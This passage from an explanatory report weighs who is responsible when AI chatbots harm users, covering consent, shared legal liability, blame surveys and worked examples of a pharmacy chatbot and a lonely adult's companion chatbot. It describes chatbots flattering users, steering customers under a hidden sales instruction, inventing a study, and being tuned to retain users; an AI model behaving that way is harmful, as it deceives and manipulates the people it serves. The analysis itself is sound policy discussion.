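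The position is strongest as an argument against paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Adults may drink, gamble and stay in disappointing marriages, so it seems odd to stop them from talking to a chatbot all evening. An outsider who calls an AI companion a poor substitute for friends may not know what alternatives the user has. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. They suggest that users' approval of disempowering conversations may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

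However, consent means little if people don't know what they are accepting. A smoker can read that cigarettes cause cancer and decide to smoke anyway, but someone who reads that a chatbot may flatter them still can't tell when it is doing so. The experiment on such warnings found no clear effect on people's judgement. Users can't consent to a hidden sales target at all, because they don't know it exists. Sharma and colleagues likewise see more potential for harm when people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

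A 13-year-old can understand the sentence "this is an AI" without being able to judge what a year of confiding in it might do. An adult in a manic episode may temporarily be unable to judge this either, even if they could have given valid consent a month earlier. A company that relies on consent therefore needs some way to notice when a user can't give it.

### Sharing duties by law

The fourth position gives several parties duties and has the state enforce at least some of those duties. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) proposes shared responsibility for children's companion robots, based on a survey of 72 Americans about the shutdown of a robot called Moxie. Participants thought the company, parents, developers and government all had a duty to the children who had become attached to it. The Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* supports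 mandatory rules for chatbots. China's rules, the fullest example in force, impose duties on companies and app stores and give guardians a role.

When several parties share a duty, each may leave it to the others. A company can blame inattentive parents, and parents can assume that a regulator has checked the app. One legal remedy is joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. If each defendant pays only its own share, the rich one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. This protects people when a start-up goes bankrupt, but it is hard on a company that did almost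 nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues would limit it to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

Paternalism is a more serious objection to this position than to the others, because a state can impose one idea of a healthy life on everybody. It can also use safety rules to control what people discuss, as China does. These objections are stronger against limits on what adults may do than against requirements that companies test their products, disclose sponsorship and let people leave. A workable version would assign each duty to the party that can see the problem and change it, so that shared responsibility does not make everyone responsible for everything.

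### Whom the public blames

The Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,454 Canadians who is primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people. Most (56%) chose AI companies, while 12% chose parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% government. Because "AI companies" covers both, the survey can't show whether people hold developers or deployers primarily responsible.

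When a company's chatbot gives wrong information, 54% of respondents to a YouGov survey hold the company using it primarily responsible, 26% its developer and 3% customers. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* gives the sample as 18,000 consumers in 17 markets. This gives some support for holding deployers primarily responsible, but people may judge a wrong delivery date differently from a chatbot that encourages a delusion. In a US poll described in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% of respondents said that companies definitely or probably should be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. Neither survey asked about an adult who had become dependent on a chatbot they enjoyed.

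People may also blame the AI itself, which can't pay anyone. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed using the computer as a scapegoat among four barriers to accountability, a warning that Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisited in 2022. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the person using the AI and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

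In one case, three participants initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%. Across all the judgements that had blamed the AI, victims or users took on some of its share in 73%. Some of this happened because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%. After adjusting for that, the figure was 27%.

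The accidents did not involve manipulation, and some of the blame may have been deserved, because the user in the kidnapping case was the criminal. But when a chatbot manipulates someone, the user is usually also the victim, so any blame shifted from the AI to either role would reduce that person's compensation.

### A shopping assistant with a favourite

Suppose Maria's pharmacy steers 1,000 customers to the branded tablet, and each pays €10 more for no benefit, for a total loss of €10,000. They could protect themselves by asking a pharmacist, at a cost of perhaps €4 each in time, or €4,000 in all. The pharmacy could delete the instruction for almost nothing. It would also lose its extra profit, but that money was coming from customers and isn't a cost of preventing the harm. The pharmacy is clearly the least-cost avoider, so the deployer-first position is right here.

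Leaving responsibility with customers is the worst option. They would have to spend €4,000 to guard against a line of text, and most wouldn't know they needed to. A notice that the pharmacy earns more from the brand would help, but only if the pharmacy wrote it honestly.

Holding the developer responsible first is also unattractive if it means checking every shop's instructions, since most instructions to sell things are harmless. The developer becomes responsible when the model adds claims the shop didn't ask for. If the pharmacy wrote only "recommend the brand" and the model made up a study showing that generics fail, the developer could have found that tendency in testing and reduced it for every shop at once. The pharmacy would still be responsible to Maria for the false claim, but could try to recover its losses from the developer. If the brand's manufacturer paid for each sale knowing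 how the chatbot made them, it should bear part of the cost too. A regulator could investigate by posing as a customer, then asking to see the system prompt.

### A lonely adult and a general chatbot

Another example is a 50-year-old man who lives alone and spends four hours every evening talking to a general-purpose chatbot. One company trained the model and runs the product, so it doesn't matter whether developers or deployers bear responsibility first. Nobody has given the chatbot a hidden aim. He knows it is an AI, pays for it willingly, and says talking to it is the best part of his day.

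The argument for holding him responsible is much stronger than it was for Maria. The company can see his four hours of use, but not whether they replace time with friends or fill an empty evening. He knows, and his sister or doctor might find out if they asked. Hours of use alone are therefore a poor reason for the company to cut him off.

He has consented to long conversations, but not to a style of reply that the company chose because it kept people like him from leaving. He can't compare his chatbot with a version that was equally kind but encouraged him to ring his sister, whereas the company can run that comparison on thousands of users. The company should therefore find out what its product does to its heaviest users, stop rewarding the model for time spent, and let him leave when he says goodnight. Once it has done this, how he spends his evenings is up to him.

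If the man becomes depressed, a lawsuit will probably not help him. Suppose 20 in every 100 such users would become depressed anyway, and the chatbot's design raises this to 22. The chance that the design caused the depression of any one of the 22 is about 9%, so a court that requires proof that it more likely than not did so would compensate none of them. If the court compensated all 22, the company would pay for eleven times the harm it did. Duties that apply before the harm occurs avoid this problem. A regulator that required the company to test the design in a trial among heavy users could make it fix the design without anyone having to identify the two people it hurt.
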